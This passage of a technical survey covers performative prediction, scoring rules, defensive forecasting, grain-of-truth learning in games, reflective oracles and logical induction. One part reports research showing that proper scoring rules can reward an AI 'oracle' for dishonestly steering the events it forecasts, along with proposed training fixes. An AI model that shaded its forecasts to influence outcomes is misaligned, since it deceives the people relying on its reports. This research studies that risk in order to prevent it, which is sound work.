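They also show that stable and optimal points lie close together when the environment responds weakly. The gap is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much a change in the outcome can change the loss. In the example, L is 1, so the bound is 0.5. The true gap is 0.4. Even a stable point close to an optimal one can have a high loss. If the station ran dry with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, retraining would converge to 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Publishing either 0 or 1 would lower the loss to 0.20.

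This framework covers an environment that reacts to the current model but has no memory of earlier ones. Deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution, so drivers respond only to this week's forecast. If a false alarm could bankrupt the station, a map from models to distributions would not describe the problem, because the bankruptcy would still affect outcomes after the model changed.

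### Paying a forecaster to be honest

A scoring rule assigns a forecaster a score based on the forecast and the outcome. It is *strictly proper* if, whatever the forecaster believes about the event, only reporting that belief maximizes their expected score. The Brier score with its sign reversed is one example. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on these rules assumes the forecast does not affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated as early as 1956.

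In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that can influence the outcome. They are motivated by a proposal to make AI safer by building an "oracle" that only answers questions, which would be less safe if its training rewarded it for steering events. They count a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent, meaning that it equals what the forecaster believes after making it. They prove that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes rewards a dishonest forecast, even where exactly one honest forecast exists and the environment dampens the forecast's influence. This is also the normal case. If the environment's response is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the highest-scoring forecast is dishonest with probability 1, unless it assigns some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

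The error depends on how strongly the environment responds to the forecast. For a yes/no event and the Brier score, the error is at most the slope of the response times the forecast's distance from 0.5. For the gas station, this bound is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual error is 0.2. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear responses, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average error of 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities.

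With only two outcomes, a better rule can make the error arbitrarily small. One example is an exponential rule whose expected score is e^(Kp) · (1 + K(q − p)), where q is again the probability of the event. If q is fixed, the best report is p = q, so the rule is proper. If q = 0.3 + 0.5p, the best report is 0.6 + 1/K. With K = 100, the website publishes 0.61 and the station runs dry with probability 0.605. However, the same misreport lowers the expected score e^10, or about 22,000, times as much when the true probability is 0.6 as when it is 0.5. A forecaster trained on such a rule would have little reason to be careful at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that makes the error this small has extreme differences in penalty, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

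In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already used a model with audits to show that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids this in the model. Oesterheld and colleagues also suggest changing the training procedure instead of the scoring rule. Training can hold the outcome probabilities fixed while it improves the forecast and only then let them respond, as retraining does. This can converge to a self-consistent forecast without ever rewarding the forecaster for influencing the outcome.

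### When no forecast is self-consistent

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and independently Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to show that a correct public forecast exists if the public's response is continuous. For a single event, suppose that publishing the probability p makes the event's actual probability f(p). Since f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, a continuous f must satisfy f(p) = p for some p from 0 to 1.

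If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at a threshold, there may be no forecast that matches the probability it produces. Suppose a station always runs out of fuel unless the fuel company sends an extra tanker, which it does whenever the forecast probability of a shortage, p, is 0.5 or higher. A forecast of 0.5 or more prevents the shortage and is therefore too high, while any lower forecast lets the shortage happen and is too low. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues use the same rule as their example of an environment without a stable point. The loss is lowest at p = 0.5, even though the shortage never happens at that forecast.

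Statisticians met this problem in a debate about *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of about 30%, and likewise for every other value. Philip Dawid had shown in 1982 that a coherent Bayesian assigns probability 1 to being calibrated, which raised the question of whether some prior would guarantee calibration whatever the weather did. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none does. Dawid's comment on the paper, *The impossibility of inductive inference*, gives the now-standard explanation. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, then it always rains on days with low forecasts and never on other days, so no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated. Thomas Cover's opponent, who waits for a prediction and announces the opposite, works in the same way.

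Under Dawid's rule, a Bayesian forecaster never gives the actual outcome a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per round, or 6.93 after ten rounds. If one of its hypotheses predicted the whole sequence correctly and had a prior weight of 1/1,000, the mixture bound from the previous section would limit the forecaster's total loss to ln(1,000) ≈ 6.91, which is a contradiction. Any positive prior weight leads to the same contradiction after enough rounds, so no hypothesis with positive weight predicts the sequence, however large the class is. An agent's limited size is one reason the truth may be missing from its hypotheses, but an environment that reads its forecasts can exclude the truth even if size is no obstacle.

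In a 1998 paper, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra avoided this problem by letting the forecaster randomize. Suppose the website tosses a coin to choose between publishing 0.49 and 0.51. An opponent who must decide the outcome before the toss can't arrange a shortage after every 0.49 and none after every 0.51, so shortages are about equally common after both. If they occur more than half the time, the site raises both forecasts. Choosing forecasts along these lines gives approximate calibration against every such opponent. But this guarantee doesn't cover the fuel company, because it reads the forecast after the toss.

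### Defensive forecasting

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) introduced a method that works even when the outcome can depend on the forecast. It represents a test of the forecasts as a gambler called Skeptic, and the forecasts fail the test if she grows rich. The forecast p is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Before each forecast, Skeptic announces how many tickets she would buy at every possible price, with negative numbers for tickets she would sell. A test of calibration around 0.3, for example, buys tickets at prices near 0.3 if the event has so far happened too often after such forecasts.

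Vovk and colleagues prove that the forecaster can keep the bettor from gaining anything, as long as her announced purchases vary continuously with the price. If she would buy at some prices and sell at others, there is a price at which she would do neither, and the forecaster publishes it. If she would buy at every price, the forecaster publishes 1, and she pays 1 for a ticket worth at most 1. If she would sell at every price, the forecaster publishes 0, and she sells her tickets for nothing. The forecaster's choice never depends on the outcome, so the result holds no matter who chooses the outcome or what they know.

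Dawid's rule does not contradict this. A Skeptic who bought below 0.5 and sold at 0.5 or above would win every round, but her purchases jump at 0.5 without passing through zero. Against continuous tests, the forecasts move closer and closer to 0.5, some just below it and some at or above it. Each forecast is as wrong about its own week as before, but an observer could detect this only by distinguishing forecasts on the two sides of 0.5 with unlimited precision.

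Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, describe the method as correcting past errors and show how much depends on the choice of test. If the only requirement is that the average forecast match the average outcome, a forecaster can start with 0 and then repeat the previous outcome each time. The two averages then differ by at most 1/T after T rounds. In the tanker example, this rule forecasts 0, 1, 0, 1 while the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 0. After a thousand weeks both averages are exactly 0.5, even though every forecast was as wrong as possible. Stricter tests rule this out, and for a broad family of them the average discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Perdomo and Recht say that using such a record as a guide to the next outcome depends on assuming that the process stays stable.

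*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses these algorithms to answer Morgenstern. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had shown that a self-consistent forecast exists when the response is continuous, but not how to find it. Perdomo's learner runs a calibration algorithm for n rounds in the real environment and saves the forecasting rule used in each round. For each later forecast, it picks one of the n rules at random. This works for all responses to the published forecast, including discontinuous ones, provided the response stays the same over time and the forecast affects only the outcome, not the features it is based on. With a million rounds and 1,000 tests that vary continuously with the forecast, the discrepancy in every test is at most about 0.045, with probability 99%.

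Defensive forecasting handles one kind of self-reference that seemed insurmountable in 1985. The forecaster doesn't need a hypothesis that describes the world, itself, or its own influence. Logical induction also uses a fixed-point argument, in its case to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

### Which calibrated forecast?

Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can still have a high loss. Suppose that a forecast of p gives the event probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single forecast equals the probability it produces, but a forecaster can pass every continuous test with arbitrarily small error by tossing a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number just above it. The resulting Brier loss is about 0.25, practically the worst possible in this environment. Publishing 0 would be wrong by one percentage point, but it would make the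 event almost perfectly predictable, with a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 0.01.

A calibrated forecaster cannot tell from its record what outcomes other forecasts would have produced, because the calibration guarantee only compares its forecasts with the outcomes that followed them. An agent choosing an action needs to compare the outcomes that its possible actions would produce. The clearest example is Newcomb's problem, where the environment predicts the agent's choice.

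Several self-consistent forecasts can also exist side by side. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and its readers respond so that the actual probability is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 for the probability of a bank run are all self-consistent. Retraining from 0.5 leads down to 0.1, and retraining from 0.7 leads up to 0.9, so the initial forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive. The Brier loss is 0.24 at 0.6 and 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so it ranks a likely run and likely survival equally. The exponential rule favors the likely run, because its expected score for a self-consistent forecast p is e^(Kp), which grows with p.

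If a forecaster prefers 0.1, the preference must come from something other than accuracy. Perdomo points out that the loss can include this preference, for instance by penalizing the event itself. The forecaster then chooses a forecast for its effects, which makes the forecast an action.

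## Learners that must predict other learners and themselves

Perdomo's method for finding accurate performative forecasts works only if the environment always responds to a forecast in the same way, which another learner doesn't do. If the fuel company studies the website's record and revises its plans, the company and the website are each trying to learn a rule that keeps changing because the other is learning too.

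Game theorists study this problem in repeated games. In matching pennies, Anna and Ben each show heads or tails. Anna wins the round if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only equilibrium of a single round is for each player to show heads with probability one half. How two players might learn to play an equilibrium is a separate question.

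Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, answered it for Bayesian players. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees every past move and has a prior over the other's strategies. A strategy is a rule that gives a next move, or probabilities over next moves, for every history of play. Each player chooses a strategy that maximizes their expected discounted payoff given their beliefs. These beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if each player gives positive prior probability to the strategy the other actually uses. Kalai and Lehrer prove that under this condition the players eventually predict future play accurately, and their play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

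The first half of the result resembles the mixture bound. Because Anna gives Ben's strategy positive prior weight, her total log loss over the whole game is at most a fixed amount more than that of someone who knows his strategy, so her predictions become nearly right. Each player then responds optimally to nearly correct beliefs about what will happen. They may still be wrong about what would follow moves that nobody makes, but in a repeated game with visible moves and known payoffs, some Nash equilibrium produces almost the same play as theirs.

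The condition holds in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both players earn 2 per round if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other nothing. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some round t, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. Each assigns positive prior probability to every t, including "never". The best response is a strategy of the same kind, because the only real decision is when to defect first. Each player's prior therefore contains the other's strategy. Either one player defects and both defect forever after, or both keep cooperating and grow confident that this will last.

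The theorem requires an infinite game. Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that the same condition does not imply even approximate Nash play in games with a long but finite horizon.

### Why a grain of truth is hard to have

A natural prior fails even in matching pennies. Suppose Anna believes that Ben tosses a coin of fixed but unknown bias in every round, and he believes the same of her. Anna updates on his past moves and plays the side she thinks he is more likely to show, so the history determines her move except when she is exactly indifferent. Tosses of a coin with fixed bias don't depend on the history, so neither player's prior gives any weight to the other's actual strategy. Each player's best response uses the whole set of hypotheses, so it is more complicated than any strategy in the set.

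Ben can do still better if he knows Anna's prior. He can compute her forecast, work out what she will play, and play the opposite, much as Dawid's rule made the weather contradict the forecast. If Anna added Ben's strategy to her prior, her forecasts would change, and so would his best response. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this circularity as the core of the grain-of-truth problem. A solution needs a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that class.

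John Nachbar proved in 1997 that this difficulty arises in a large family of repeated games. If each player can learn to predict a reasonably varied set of strategies, and the two sets are about equally rich, then at least one player's best response lies outside the set that the other can learn to predict.

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) show that in some very simple games, players who don't know each other's payoffs almost never learn to predict each other even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium.

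The reason is easiest to see in matching pennies between two players, Anna and Ben, who care only about the current round. Suppose chance shifts each player's payoffs slightly before the game, and only that player knows the result. Anna has a reason to randomize only if her forecast of Ben's move makes heads and tails equally good for her. There are only countably many histories at which she could make a forecast, while her payoffs come from a continuous range, so with probability 1 she is never indifferent. The same is true of Ben, so both play a definite side in every round. If both forecasts were nearly right, Anna would match Ben's move and Ben would avoid matching hers, which is impossible, so in every round at least one forecast is badly wrong. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, at least one of their priors must therefore lack a grain of truth.

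### Oracles for programs that use the same oracle

Universal priors have the same problem, since AIXI is not among its own hypotheses. Computer scientists often study uncomputable objects by imagining an oracle, a device that answers questions no program can settle. A halting oracle, for example, can tell whether any ordinary program ever stops. It can't do this for every program that consults it, because such a program could query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite. Answering questions about those programs takes a stronger oracle, and so on up an infinite hierarchy. An agent using one of these oracles could predict only agents at lower levels.

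Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective oracles* in 2015 so that agents could reason about other agents as powerful as themselves. Programs can toss coins and ask the oracle whether a program M outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. If M sometimes runs forever, the oracle treats the probability of that happening as divided between outputs 0 and 1 in some fixed way.

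A program can be written to contradict the oracle. It queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be false. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rules allow a random answer in that case. If the threshold were 0.3 instead, the oracle would answer yes 70% of the time, and the program would output 1 the other 30%.

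Any single answer can look wrong once the program has acted on it, but the oracle's answer is about the probability before the coin lands. Under Dawid's rule, no forecast was self-consistent because the response jumped at 0.5. Random answers fill in such jumps, which allowed Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano to prove by a fixed-point argument that reflective oracles exist.

The same device solves matching pennies. Anna's program checks whether Ben's will play heads with probability above one half. If so, it plays heads, and if not, tails. Ben's program runs the same check on Anna's, but plays tails if so and heads if not. If Ben's probability of heads were above one half, Anna would certainly play heads, and Ben would then certainly play tails, which is a contradiction. A probability below one half leads to a similar contradiction. Both probabilities must therefore be exactly one half, which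 is the Nash equilibrium.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein extend this to learning agents in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their hypothesis class consists of all environments that programs with a reflective oracle can generate. Such programs can also compute a Bayesian mixture over the class and a policy that is optimal for the mixture. An environment containing several agents that follow such policies therefore belongs to the class, and each agent gives it positive weight.

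Having a grain of truth does not ensure good play when the agents must also learn how their environment works. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike gives an example in which a Bayesian agent ends up playing suboptimally. Agents that use Thompson sampling explore more and converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. This doesn't imply that they will cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium.

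Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein also showed that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although it can't determine when they have settled. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor construct limit-computable strategies that have a grain of truth in any computable game. Players using them reach approximate Nash equilibria even if they don't know the game at the start. The paper also gives a limit-computable oracle for programs with any finite set of outputs, not only 0 and 1.

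The search for this oracle proceeds in stages. At stage k, it sets the probability of each answer to a multiple of 2^(−k), and later stages refine these probabilities by ever smaller amounts. After stage 10, refinements can move a probability by at most 1/1,024 in total. But the search may find that a program it had treated as producing no output does produce one. It then has to go back and change earlier answers, so nobody running it can be sure that an answer is final.

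Kosoy objects that all the agents must share one oracle. Suppose Anna and Ben are each choosing a side of the road to drive on. Each asks an oracle whether the other will drive on the right with probability above one half, and drives on the right if the answer is yes and on the left if it is no. The oracle's answers are consistent if both drive on the right, both drive on the left, or both choose by a fair coin toss. If Anna's oracle predicts that both will drive on the right and Ben's predicts that both will drive on the left, they will crash, even though each was certain of what the other would do. Sharing an oracle means that the agents have agreed on an equilibrium in advance, but a theory of learning ought to explain how they come to agree.

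A partial reply is that agents could share an oracle without any common device by all running the same search, since the search is a definite procedure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that agents with different priors can use the same reflective oracle, so they don't need to agree on their beliefs. They would still all have to use the same search, and this reply includes no account of how that would happen.

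### A prior over universes that contain the agent

The agents described so far predict one another but treat their own actions as free inputs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* has each agent predict itself as well. The paper defines a *universe* as a probability distribution over the whole sequence of the agent's actions and percepts, so a universe describes both the agent's policy and its environment. The agent has a prior over universes and predicts with their weighted mixture, ρ. It treats its own actions as evidence, as joint AIXI does, but joint AIXI's prior may not include its own behavior.

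The agent uses ρ to predict what would follow each possible action and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It plans later actions in the same way. This requires ρ to give positive probability to every finite history, because otherwise the prediction after an action the agent is sure it won't take would be undefined.

The true universe υ combines the actual environment with the policy the agent actually follows. The grain-of-truth condition is that there is a constant C > 0 such that

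ρ(h) ≥ C · υ(h) for every finite history h.

If υ is one of the universes in the prior, C can be its prior weight. Under this condition, the merging-of-opinions theorem implies that the total variation distance between the predictions of ρ and υ for the entire future goes to zero with probability 1. These predictions include the later actions of the agent itself and of the other agents. The theorem does not require the environment to follow a stable pattern, so the other agents can keep learning.

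The condition is harder to meet than it looks because the agent computes its policy from its prior, so changing the prior can change the true universe that the prior has to cover.

The paper describes such agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in. Suppose every universe in the prior is deterministic, so each one fixes what the agent will do and how much reward it will get. To evaluate an action, the agent ignores the universes in which it does something else and averages the rewards in the rest. It takes the action with the highest average, and the next percept rules out more universes. There is only one actual universe, and the action was always part of it, but the agent sees itself as choosing among many. If the grain-of-truth condition holds, the agent's predictions become indistinguishable from predictions based on the actual universe.

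A repeated prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy shows how this affects behavior. The agent cares only about the current round and doesn't know that its opponent is a copy. Its prior gives probability α to the hypothesis that both players follow the same policy, and otherwise it assumes that the two policies are independent. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the opponent is a copy is

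α / (α + (1 − α) · mₖ),

where mₖ is the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy defects k times in a row against a defector. The matching moves are evidence for a copy, because independent policies would have matched only by chance. With the payoffs above, cooperation has the higher expected reward once this probability exceeds one half.

Suppose α = 0.1 and mₖ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 2^(−k). After three rounds the probability is about 0.40, and after four it is just over 0.50. Both agents therefore defect four times and then cooperate forever. With α = 0.04, the probability never reaches one half, so they always defect. The agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, even though that choice doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. Whether this is a sound way to decide is a question for decision theory.

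In repeated games with visible moves, these agents converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each policy is optimal given the agent's beliefs and those beliefs match what happens. This guarantee is weak in environments with unknown rewards. The paper proves that, for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies such an equilibrium. For example, an agent that believes any departure from its routine would be disastrous will keep to the routine and never see evidence against the belief.

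### What remains uncomputable

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs suitable priors in two ways. One uses reflective oracles, and the other uses a new oracle that answers questions only about the mixture ρ, such as whether ρ gives the next bit a probability above p. The programs in the mixture can consult this oracle too. It leaves out the probability that a program runs forever, whereas a reflective oracle divides that probability between the outputs. However, the new oracle requires all the agents to have the same prior, and each agent can make only a bounded number of queries per action, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future.

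An actual agent could not run either construction, because the mixture includes programs that may never finish, and even a limit-computable oracle doesn't indicate when its answers are final. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead and relying on the self-model for the rest is not enough either. The paper gives a computable environment in which such a planner never converges to the best response to its own beliefs, even though those beliefs contain a grain of truth. The paper's proof that agents using the new oracle converge requires them to look further and further ahead.

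These agents belong to their own hypothesis class because they and the universes they consider have access to the same oracle. This solves the problem that AIXI is outside its own hypothesis class, but it doesn't make the agent smaller than its world. Emmy would still need to predict other learners using limited memory and time.

### Players who never model each other

Learning theory offers an approach that takes much less computation, in which players don't try to predict each other. Each player follows an algorithm such as weighted majority, with actions in place of hypotheses, and keeps its regret low whatever the others do. This leads to a different kind of equilibrium, called a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a device draws a combination of moves at random and shows each player only their own move, and no player can gain by disobeying. A traffic light is an example, since a driver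 who sees green expects the other driver to stop.

Suppose that after T rounds neither player has a regret of more than εT. Each player's average payoff is then at most ε below what any single fixed action would have earned against the other's actual moves. The frequencies of the joint moves therefore form, up to ε, a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which each player must decide whether to follow a recommended action before hearing it. A full correlated equilibrium requires low *swap regret*, which also counts what a player could have gained by replacing one action with another wherever they used it. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1997, and Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in 2000, gave learning procedures under which the frequencies of joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria.

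These procedures don't need a grain of truth, and they take little computation. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, the weighted-majority bound on expected regret is about 118, or 1.2% of rounds. In matching pennies, each player can therefore expect to win at least 48.8% of rounds.

The guarantee applies to the record as a whole, so individual rounds can be far from equilibrium. Suppose Anna repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, tails, while Ben repeatedly plays heads, tails, tails, heads. Each wins half the rounds, and neither has any regret or swap regret at the end of a cycle. Yet every move is predictable, and a player who noticed the other's pattern could win every round. A Bayesian player whose prior included that pattern would notice it.

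Regret also doesn't account for how an opponent would have reacted to different play. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating in any round, whatever the other player does. A player's regret is therefore at least the number of rounds in which they cooperated, so a learner whose average regret goes to zero must end up defecting in almost every round. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move, the learner then earns about 1 per round, while steady cooperation would have earned 2. Ordinary regret leaves out this loss because it is calculated with tit-for-tat's moves held fixed. Policy regret includes it by comparing the learner's earnings with what another policy would have earned if the opponent had reacted to that policy.

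## Uncertainty about the results of computation

The reflective oracles of the previous section instantly report how a program is likely to behave, but Emmy has to work it out. Suppose she has the complete source code and input of a machine she needs to predict. She could run the code herself, but if that takes a year and she must act within a minute, she will have to act without knowing what the machine will do.

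*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) distinguishes *logical* uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of computation, from *empirical* uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know how an unseen coin landed has empirical uncertainty, which only an observation can remove. Uncertainty about whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd is logical, because the definition of π already settles the question and a person can work out the answer without observing anything new.

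### Why probability theory assumes the answers

By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in logic any statement implies a mathematical truth. An agent that obeys the laws must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the agent must assign probability 0 to its being one. A probability of 10% violates the laws in both cases, though it is the obvious answer for anyone who hasn't done the calculation. I. J. Good had recognized this problem by 1950.

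A standard argument for these laws is that an agent who breaks them will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose Emmy would buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. Anyone who has calculated the digit can take money from her without risk. By this standard, it is irrational to be unsure of any mathematical fact.

Even with unlimited time, Emmy couldn't meet the standard, because no algorithm can determine, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it follows from the axioms. Yet the earlier guarantees assume much of this knowledge. For example, a learner that predicts with a Bayesian mixture has to compute the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data.

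Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the result of a calculation, and an agent facing it needs a probability for that result before the calculation is finished. Computational learning theory, which began with Valiant's requirement that learning take only polynomial time, deals with a different problem. It limits how long the learner may take to find a good rule, but the learner is still uncertain about the distribution D, which examples provide information about. The theorist proves in advance that the algorithm will finish in time, so the learner doesn't need to assign probabilities to the results of calculations it hasn't done.

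### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the Dutch book standard so that a limited reasoner can meet it. The reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language and revises the prices daily. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. A slow *deductive process* outputs theorems over time. For example, by day n it might have output every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.

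A *trader* is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day's. The program must produce the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, and the size of each order must vary continuously with the prices.

A trader's holdings on a given day have a value under each way of labeling the sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems published so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days and labelings, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

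A trader can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two sentences is true but can prove neither one. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents, spending $5. Each share is worth $1 if its sentence is true, so once the theorem is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 under every assignment of truth values that is still possible. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat this forever, so a logical inductor has to correct them.

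The same reasoning shows that prices can approach the right value before a proof is found. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but there is no general proof that it does. For each n, the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but proving it by running the program might take until day 2^n. If the price of the nth sentence on day n kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents and start again. The price on day n must therefore approach $1, long before the proof appears.

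The price of each sentence also converges. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining 20 cents each time. The Bayesian learner with no hypothesis for a fair coin never converged in this way. In the limit, a logical inductor's prices obey all the laws of probability, including the requirement that theorems have probability 1.

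The halting problem is a harder test, since no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. If a program runs forever but the axioms can't prove it, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to "this program stops" stays above zero, even in the limit. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to "this program stops within f(n) steps" approaches zero, so the probability that the program finishes in any reasonable time becomes negligible.

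### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, and treats each pair as a trader. A trader makes no trades on any day when its program fails to produce a valid strategy within the time limit. The list contains every efficient trader, and the algorithm admits one more trader from it each day.

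The algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could lose more than the copy's budget. It combines all the copies into one large trader, the *trading firm*, giving the copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the trading firm can lose at most $2.

The algorithm then sets each day's prices by extending the idea of defensive forecasting to many sentences at once. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which the firm buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, and such trades can't make money. These exact prices may be irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, which keeps its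 total gain over all days below $1.

If any trader exploited the market, one of its entries in the firm would make unlimited profits. The firm would too, since the other entries can lose only $2. But the firm gains less than $1, so no trader exploits the market.

### A distant digit of π

Let the nth sentence be "The digit of π at position A(n, n) is a 7," where A is the Ackermann function. A grows so fast that nobody could write out A(4, 4) in full. The sentences are short, but after the first few, deduction settles the nth sentence only long after day n.

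Suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n kept returning to 8 cents. A trader could buy a share at that price, wait until the sentence was proved or disproved, and then buy a share in a later one. If a tenth of the sentences it bought were true, 100 shares would cost $8 and pay about $10. Each wait might be immensely long, but the criterion doesn't limit how long a trader can take. If the price kept returning to 12 cents, another trader could profit by selling. The price on day n therefore approaches 10 cents, as do the prices for the other nine possible digits.

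This argument requires 7s to make up a tenth of the digits the trader bets on, not only a tenth of all digits. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore assume that the sentences are *pseudorandom*, meaning that they are true 10% of the time on every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can pick out, even if the rule can use the market's prices. Nobody has proved this for the digits of π. If some of them could be predicted efficiently, a trader could profit until the prices reflected the pattern.

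Sensible prices can look badly calibrated. Suppose sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each cluster is tied to one distant digit of π. All the sentences in a cluster are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. For someone who can't predict the digits, 50% is the right probability for each sentence, but the billion sentences in the tenth cluster are either all true or all false. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the fraction of true sentences settles down. If it does, the average price matches it in the long run. If it doesn't, the average error may not stay close to zero, but it keeps returning there.

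### A sentence about its own price

For each n, let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences makes this possible, because the prices come from a computation that arithmetic can describe. A share in χₙ is worth $1 if that day's price is below 80 cents and nothing otherwise, so the price can never equal the share's value.

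Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n converges to 80 cents as n grows. A trader could gain 30 cents per share by buying if the price kept returning to 70 cents, or 90 cents per share by selling if it kept returning to 90 cents. As in defensive forecasting, the continuity requirement keeps traders from exploiting the jump when the price is very close to 80 cents.

The prices can't stay on one side of the threshold either. If they were always just below 80 cents, every sentence would be true, and a trader could keep buying for about 80 cents and collecting $1. If they were always at or above 80 cents, every sentence would be false, and a trader could keep selling at a profit. The fraction of true sentences must keep returning to about 80%, so to any efficient trader each sentence looks about 80% likely to be true. Anyone who can calculate the price precisely enough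 will still know whether the sentence is true.

The inductor can have accurate beliefs about itself without simulating itself, which is the important point for an embedded agent. Traders don't need to reproduce the market, because they have access to its prices. A logical inductor learns to accurately price a regular series of statements about its own current prices, except where the price in question is too close to the limit given in the statement. Similar theorems describe how far it trusts its own future beliefs.

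### Traders compared with experts

Traders play much the same role as the hypotheses, or "experts", in the weighted majority algorithm. In both cases, the algorithm combines many simple strategies and ensures that none of them does much better than the combination. But an expert has to predict every outcome, whereas a trader can specialize in one kind of error. For example, if a sentence costs 30 cents and its negation costs 40 cents, a trader can buy both and gain 30 cents whichever is true.

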